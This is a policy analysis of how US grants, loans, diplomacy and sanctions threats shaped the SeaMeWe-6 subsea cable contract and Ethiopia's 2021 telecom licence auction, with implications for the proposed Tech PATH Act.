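Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of international internet traffic. A long one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so telecoms and technology companies usually share the cost. The consortium behind the SeaMeWe-6 cable had more than a dozen members, including Microsoft, Orange of France, Bharti Airtel of India, Singtel of Singapore and China's three big state-owned carriers.

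The fullest account of the contest is Reuters' *U.S. and China wage war beneath the waves*, based on interviews with six people involved in the deal. They said the consortium chose HMN Tech, a Chinese cable company, in early 2020. Huawei, formerly its majority owner, says it sold its whole stake that year. HMN Tech was the fastest-growing company in its industry, and SeaMeWe-6 would have been its largest project so far.

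HMN Tech's main advantage was its price, which large subsidies from Beijing helped keep down. According to a longer version of the Reuters report, carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, the members verbally agreed on video calls in mid-2020 to choose HMN Tech, with SubCom as the reserve. They later disagreed about the choice, and in February 2021 they let both companies make a final offer.

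| Approximate offer | HMN Tech | SubCom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bid | $500 million | $750 million | $250 million |
| Final offer, February 2021 | $475 million | $600 million | $125 million |

SubCom had halved the gap, but its cable still cost 26 percent more.

### Grants, letters and a threat

The U.S. Trade and Development Agency told Reuters that it had offered five telecoms companies along the route $3.8 million in training grants in return for choosing SubCom. Telecom Egypt and a Bharti Airtel subsidiary got $1 million each. Djibouti Telecom, Sri Lanka Telecom and the Maldives' Dhiraagu each got $600,000.

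SubCom itself had successfully applied for Export-Import Bank loans to support its bid. It also got help from the Commerce Department's advocacy service, which asks American embassies to support American bidders. Ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to local members of the consortium. One ambassador called choosing SubCom "an important opportunity to enhance commercial and security cooperation with the United States."

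Diplomats also gave a harsher warning to telecoms executives in at least five countries. They said the United States might soon impose sanctions on HMN Tech, which would prevent American technology companies, likely the cable's biggest customers, from using it. One Asian executive received a printed spreadsheet showing how sanctions would make the cable almost worthless. "They said we'd go bankrupt," the executive told Reuters, calling the argument persuasive.

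American officials also warned that HMN Tech could hide surveillance equipment in the cable. A senior State Department official repeated the warning to Reuters but gave no evidence.

By the end of 2020, several members were having second thoughts, mostly because they feared sanctions. The consortium voted for SubCom in late 2021. China Telecom and China Mobile, which were due to own a combined 20 percent of the cable, left the project, but China Unicom, the third Chinese carrier, stayed. Companies from Malaysia and Indonesia joined, and some existing members increased their stakes to cover the rest of the 20 percent.

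The Commerce Department put HMN Tech on its Entity List in December 2021. The listing did not by itself bar American companies from buying capacity on cables HMN Tech had built, so the penalty was narrower than the one the diplomats warned of.

SubCom announced its contract in February 2022. That June, the White House's *President Biden and G7 Leaders Formally Launch the Partnership for Global Infrastructure* (2022) credited the State Department, the Commerce Department's advocacy service, the Export-Import Bank and the Trade and Development Agency with helping to secure it. The White House mentioned the training grants but not the threat of sanctions.

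### Why the consortium changed its mind

The training grants can't explain much of the result, because they came to 3 percent of the final $125 million price gap. If 15 members had shared that gap equally, each would have paid about $8.3 million more for SubCom's cable, and even a $1 million grant would have covered only about an eighth of that. The grants may still have won some goodwill, and an executive could present them to a board as one benefit of the more expensive bid.

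SubCom's $150 million price cut was worth about 40 times as much as the grants. The Export-Import Bank's loans may have made that cut easier, although SubCom was about to lose the contract and had enough reason to lower its price anyway. Without the cut, the threat of sanctions would have had to outweigh a price gap of more than $250 million.

The threat of sanctions could outweigh SubCom's extra cost of $125 million. If sanctions would have made HMN Tech's $475 million cable worthless, the expected loss would exceed that extra cost once the members put the chance of sanctions above 26 percent. Counting lost income from customers would lower that threshold. American diplomats were visiting the members to tell them that sanctions were coming, so the members could reasonably have put the chance well above 26 percent.

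Microsoft, Singtel and Orange similarly argued to the other members that SubCom's offer was better once they counted the risk of sanctions. Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project* also attributes the reversal to the warning that Washington would ban American companies from buying capacity.

The effect of diplomacy is hard to separate from that of sanctions, because diplomats delivered the threat of sanctions. Ordinary lobbying probably mattered less than the threat, though. Chinese diplomats were lobbying too, and two Asian executives told Reuters they had heard from both sides, but only the American diplomats could threaten to take away the cable's most valuable customers.

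The consortium first chose HMN Tech because it was cheaper, which suggests that most members weren't very worried about Chinese spying. But Microsoft, Orange and Bharti Airtel worried from the start about how Washington would react. The members wanted the cheapest cable that American companies would be free to use, and by late 2021 they no longer believed HMN Tech could supply it.

This account warrants some caution. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and a company that took an American grant might prefer to say that it feared sanctions. Three of the members with second thoughts, Telecom Egypt, Sri Lanka Telecom and Bharti Airtel, benefited from grants. Still, the grants were so small compared with the extra cost that the sanctions explanation is much more convincing.

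### What Chinese companies did next

HMN Tech's market share fell, at least for a while. It had supplied 18 percent of the cable, by length, that entered service worldwide in the four years before March 2023, but its share of the cable then under development was only 7 percent, according to figures from the research company TeleGeography cited by Reuters. SeaMeWe-6 was one of several causes, as Washington had intervened in at least six cable deals in the Asia-Pacific region.

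After the American campaign kept HMN Tech out of one cable, the Chinese carriers responded by planning their own. In April 2023, TechCentral (2023) carried an agency report that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom were developing a $500 million cable called EMA, from Hong Kong to Europe via Singapore, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. HMN Tech was to make and lay it, according to Verdict.

EMA may not have gone ahead as planned. In July 2026, China Mobile described how it would link a new Asian cable, SEA-H2X, with others to form a route to the Middle East and Europe. Its statement, carried by AAP, named SeaMeWe-5 and PEACE among the long-distance cables, but not EMA. PEACE, a 25,000-kilometer cable that HMN Tech built between Asia, Africa and Europe, came into service in 2022. A company that wants to avoid Chinese-built cables on this route therefore still has to check which cable its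 traffic uses.

Other Chinese companies also moved into the market. Blacklisting one supplier doesn't stop a government with plenty of money from backing another. Nikkei's *China's subsea cable drive defies U.S. sanctions* counts more than 20 cables involving Chinese companies that were due to open in the Asia-Pacific between 2021 and 2026, and describes the rise of a second Chinese builder, FiberHome, after Washington targeted Huawei's cable business.

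Beijing used similar tactics. Two consultants told Reuters that it delayed permission for SJC2, a cable through the South China Sea, saying that the Japanese builder, NEC, might put spying equipment on it. NEC said it does not put such equipment on cables. SJC2 was evidently finished, since China Mobile now lists it among its existing systems.

### A cable two years late

SubCom began laying SeaMeWe-6 in February 2023. gCaptain reported that the consortium expected the cable to be ready by early 2025. By July 2025, SubCom had brought it ashore on both of Egypt's coasts, and the target had moved to early 2026 (MEA Tech Watch, *Telecom Egypt and SubCom Complete Dual Landings for SEA-ME-WE-6 Subsea Cable*, 2025).

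The hardest part was the Red Sea, where the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships. American sanctions, which had helped SubCom get the contract, also made work there harder, because a company that wants to lay cable through Yemeni waters may need permits from a Houthi-backed government that is under American sanctions. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in November that some companies with cables in the area were thinking of asking the U.S. Treasury for an exemption so that they could apply.

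The consortium then hoped to avoid the Red Sea by running the cable up the Persian Gulf to Bahrain and then overland through Saudi Arabia, but war also disrupted this route. Analysts said the 2026 conflict with Iran had put the Gulf work on hold, according to Total Telecom's *War in Iran sees 2Africa's Pearls extension paused*. TeleGeography's *Navigating Hostile Waters* also describes the detour as apparently delayed.

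As of September 2026, Submarine Cable Map's *SeaMeWe-6* still listed the cable as planned, with service to begin in 2027. China Unicom remains one of its 16 owners. Bangladesh's state-owned cable company expects the cable to start operating in early 2027, according to BSS's *BSCPLC refutes misleading campaign, says no shortage in international bandwidth supply* (2026).

These delays are weak evidence about SubCom, because the same wars held up several other cables and HMN Tech would have had to work in the same waters. The wait may not have hurt Bangladesh much. Its state company says it is using about 4,100 of the 7,200 gigabits per second that its two existing cables can carry, and SeaMeWe-6 would add about 30,000 more. A two-year wait would matter more to a country with less spare capacity.

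### The auction in Ethiopia

Until 2021, Ethiopia's only telecoms operator was the state-owned Ethio Telecom, which had bought much of its network from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE with money the two companies lent it. According to AidData, their 2013 loans ran for 13 years at 1.5 percentage points above a standard interbank rate, with no principal due for the first three years. Huawei later gave Ethio Telecom four more years to repay. Few Western suppliers would lend on such terms to a telecoms company in a poor country.

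The government of Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed decided to let in private competitors. It hired the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, to help design a tender for two national licenses. Several companies dropped out, leaving two groups to bid in 2021.

| | Winning group | Losing group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead companies | Vodafone of Britain and its affiliate Safaricom of Kenya | MTN of South Africa |
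| Other backers | Vodacom, Sumitomo of Japan and the British government's CDC Group | China's state-owned Silk Road Fund and others |
| Government loan on offer | Up to $500 million from the Development Finance Corporation | None reported |
| Bid for the license | $850 million | $600 million |

The Development Finance Corporation (DFC) had announced its loan offer in December 2020. The loan was meant to help the group buy a license and then design, build and run a network "utilising trusted technology," according to the DFC's statement in *Business Today*. Woo and Wexler (2021) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the DFC offered the loan on the condition that the group not spend it on Huawei or ZTE equipment.

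The condition applied to the loan, not to the whole network, and the group did buy some Chinese equipment. The same newspaper, as quoted in Slashdot's *US-Backed Consortium Beats China's for Massive 5G Contract Blanketing Ethiopia*, had cited a person familiar with the matter who thought this might happen because the project was so large and expensive.

### A loan the group never drew

Ethiopia announced the winner on May 22, 2021. Three days later, TechCentral's *US sanctions complicate Vodafone consortium’s Ethiopia entry* (2021) reported that the DFC had paused its investments in the country. The United States had just imposed sanctions over the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which had killed thousands of people.

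Safaricom's chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, said the DFC had obtained approval to finance certain projects, including the company's entry into Ethiopia, according to Money in Africa. But in July the agency said its board's approval "does not obligate DFC to move forward with the transaction" (Capacity's *Safaricom granted Ethiopian licence but is its funding in doubt?* (2021)). It was still holding back the loan at the end of October (Telecompaper's *US DFC delays USD 500 mln loan for Safaricom's Ethiopian entry* (2021)).

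Safaricom and its partners went ahead without the loan, paid the license fee and opened for business in October 2022. The loan talks ended when the IFC agreed to invest instead, according to The EastAfrican's *IFC injects $257m in Safaricom Ethiopia* (2023). By June 2023 the owners had put in $1.24 billion of their own money. The IFC added $157.4 million in equity and a $100 million loan. Most of the World Bank's support was a guarantee from MIGA, its agency that insures investors against political risk, which covered up to $1 billion of the owners' investment for ten years.

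### The network Huawei helped to build

In March 2022, a Safaricom Ethiopia executive said that Nokia would supply the core of the network and the equipment for Addis Ababa, the capital, and that Huawei would cover the rest of the country. Capacity's *Safaricom picks Huawei and Nokia for Ethiopia network* (2022) reports that the Ethiopian government and the company's shareholders had approved this. One shareholder was CDC, wholly owned by the British government, which was then making British mobile operators remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

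An American company, VMware, did supply the cloud platform that runs much of the network's software, according to ITWeb Africa's *Safaricom taps VMware to construct Greenfield network in Ethiopia* (2022). The split between Nokia and Huawei also kept Huawei out of the core, which manages the traffic and usually worries security officials most. This was better for Washington than an all-Chinese network, but far from what the phrase "trusted technology" had suggested.

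Even if the American loan had gone through, its condition might not have kept Huawei out. The group could have spent the whole $500 million on its $850 million license fee and used other money to buy from Huawei. Safaricom had also said in March 2021, before it won in Ethiopia, that it would use Nokia and Huawei for 5G in Kenya, so using the same two suppliers in both countries was an ordinary business decision.

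The 2021 contest hardly affected Ethio Telecom, which uses Chinese equipment and remains much larger than Safaricom in Ethiopia. Ethio Telecom had 83.2 million subscribers in late 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Safaricom secures Sh18 billion loan to expand operations in Ethiopia*. By then, Safaricom's losses in Ethiopia were shrinking, and it had arranged a new loan of 18 billion Kenyan shillings, or about $139 million.

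### What won the license

The winners offered $250 million more, which is the simplest explanation for the result. MTN's chief executive, Ralph Mupita, blamed the low bid on his company's limits on investment and on the terms of the license, which did not include mobile money, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN justifies low bid for Ethiopia’s telecoms licence*. Mobile money, which lets customers make payments by phone, is a large source of profit for African operators. Safaricom's group accepted the same terms and paid another $150 million for a mobile money license in 2023.

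The prospect of the DFC loan may have helped the winners bid high. If its interest rate had been 5 percentage points lower than a commercial loan's, with the principal repaid in ten equal yearly installments, they would have saved about $138 million in interest, a little more than half the amount by which they outbid MTN. A larger discount or a longer loan would have saved them more. But the owners later paid for the license and opened the network without the loan, so they could probably have outbid MTN without it.

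American sanctions almost worked against the side Washington backed. They were a response to the war and had nothing to do with Huawei, but they delayed the only American money in the contest. A weaker group might have missed its payment or given up the license.

There is little sign that diplomacy decided the outcome. Ethiopia rejected some observers' view that it had taken a side, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Ethiopian ambitions suffer setback*, and the way it ran the auction supports its denial. It had two licenses to award and received two bids, as *Vodafone et al win Ethiopia licence, but it's not over yet* points out, so it could have said yes to both Washington and Beijing. Instead it turned MTN down, presumably because $600 million was too little.

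Calling the auction a defeat for China was also an exaggeration. MTN is a South African company that had a Chinese investor. When MTN lost, the Silk Road Fund missed out on an investment, but Huawei could sell to whichever company won, and it did so.

### How far two cases can go

These two contests can't show how often American money or pressure succeeds. Both are well known partly because Washington got the result it wanted, at least at first. A ministry that accepts a Huawei loan despite an American diplomat's visit is unlikely to become the subject of a long investigation.

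SeaMeWe-6 shows that a supplier can win while charging $125 million more than a rival, so the lowest price doesn't always decide. Ethiopia shows that a bidder can win with American backing and still buy from Huawei. Neither case shows that a grant or a cheap loan can win over a buyer by itself, because the cable grants were tiny and the Ethiopian loan never arrived.

A third case partly fills that gap. HMN Tech bid for a $72.6 million cable linking three Pacific island countries, Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia. Its price was more than 20 percent below those of its French and Japanese rivals. The tender collapsed after American warnings about Chinese participation, according to Business Recorder's *Pacific undersea cable project sinks after US warns against Chinese participation*. The warnings were enough to stop the Chinese bid, but the islands still needed outside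 money to get a cable, and in December 2021 the United States, Australia and Japan said they would pay for one on the same route.

The buyers in the two main cases also differed from most of those the Tech PATH Act is meant to help. A cable company sells capacity, and losing Microsoft or Google as a customer would seriously hurt its business. A health ministry has no American customers to lose, so the threat that worked on SeaMeWe-6 would have much less effect on it. A grant might matter more to the ministry for the same reason, although neither case tests this.

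Both contests were also about physical networks. When a government downloads a Chinese AI model, American diplomats may have no bid to oppose.

### Which of these tools the bill would supply

The bill would give the State Department money for some of the methods used in these contests, but not for the one that probably mattered most.

| Tool | Use in the two contests | Under the Tech PATH Act |
|---|---|---|
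| Training | $3.8 million for five cable companies | Yes, potentially on a larger scale |
| Government credit | Export-Import Bank loans for SubCom; DFC offer in Ethiopia | Yes, from program money or other agencies |
| Embassy support | Letters and meetings in several countries | Yes, through commercial and technology officers |
| Threat of sanctions on the Chinese supplier | Used against HMN Tech | No |
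| Limits on Chinese equipment | Condition on the DFC loan | On program money, but not clearly on the buyer's own |
| Guarantees for investors | World Bank guarantees in Ethiopia | Possible, as part of blended finance |

The bill's lack of sanctions doesn't reduce Washington's powers, because the Commerce Department can already add a Chinese company to the Entity List. But the new office couldn't threaten a company with listing on its own authority, and it might not want to. A foreign ministry that hears about sanctions and subsidies in the same meeting may reasonably wonder whether Washington will someday use sanctions against the ministry's own systems.

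The bill would add the power to make grants much larger than those on the cable route. Even so, closing the $125 million gap on SeaMeWe-6 would have taken a year and a half of the program's money, at $83 million a year. Helping one or two wavering members would have been far cheaper. For example, a grant of $8.3 million would have covered the extra cost for Bangladesh's state-owned cable company if the members had split the gap equally.

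That company might have qualified for the program, but Microsoft and Orange would not, since they aren't governments. The bill's definition of a partner doesn't settle whether a state-owned telecoms company counts, which matters because companies usually buy subsea cables. The office would also have to decide what to do about co-owners like China Unicom. The bill's test of trusted technology depends on who supplies a product, so a cable built by SubCom could pass even if a Chinese state company were among its owners. The office could still refuse support because of a security assessment.

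The government already has other money for training and early planning. The U.S. Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) is still paying for cable studies, including one on an extension of the Medusa cable down Africa's Atlantic coast that could serve up to 22 countries (USTDA), and another on a proposed cable between India and Southeast Asia that would use American technology (USTDA). The Tech PATH office could use its own money after such a study, when the buyer has to choose between bids.

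The Ethiopian loan shows the risk of conditions that apply only to American money. If the program pays $10 million toward a $40 million system, the ministry can spend the grant on American software and its own $30 million on Huawei equipment. To prevent that, the office would have to apply its condition to the whole system, and some ministries would then turn the grant down. Alternatively, it could keep Chinese equipment out of only the most sensitive parts, as Safaricom chose to do. A country with an old Huawei network would find that much easier to accept.

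Timing was the other weakness in Ethiopia. The war in Tigray had already begun when the DFC announced its offer in December 2020, yet ten months later the agency was still deciding what to do about the war. The Secretary of State chaired the DFC's board at the time and would also be responsible for the new program under the bill. The program's human rights checks could improve on this record if officials finished them before a government chose its supplier, because a government that is refused early can still look for another lender. Safaricom's group had rich owners who could cover the missing money, but a health ministry that had signed a contract relying on an American promise probably could not.
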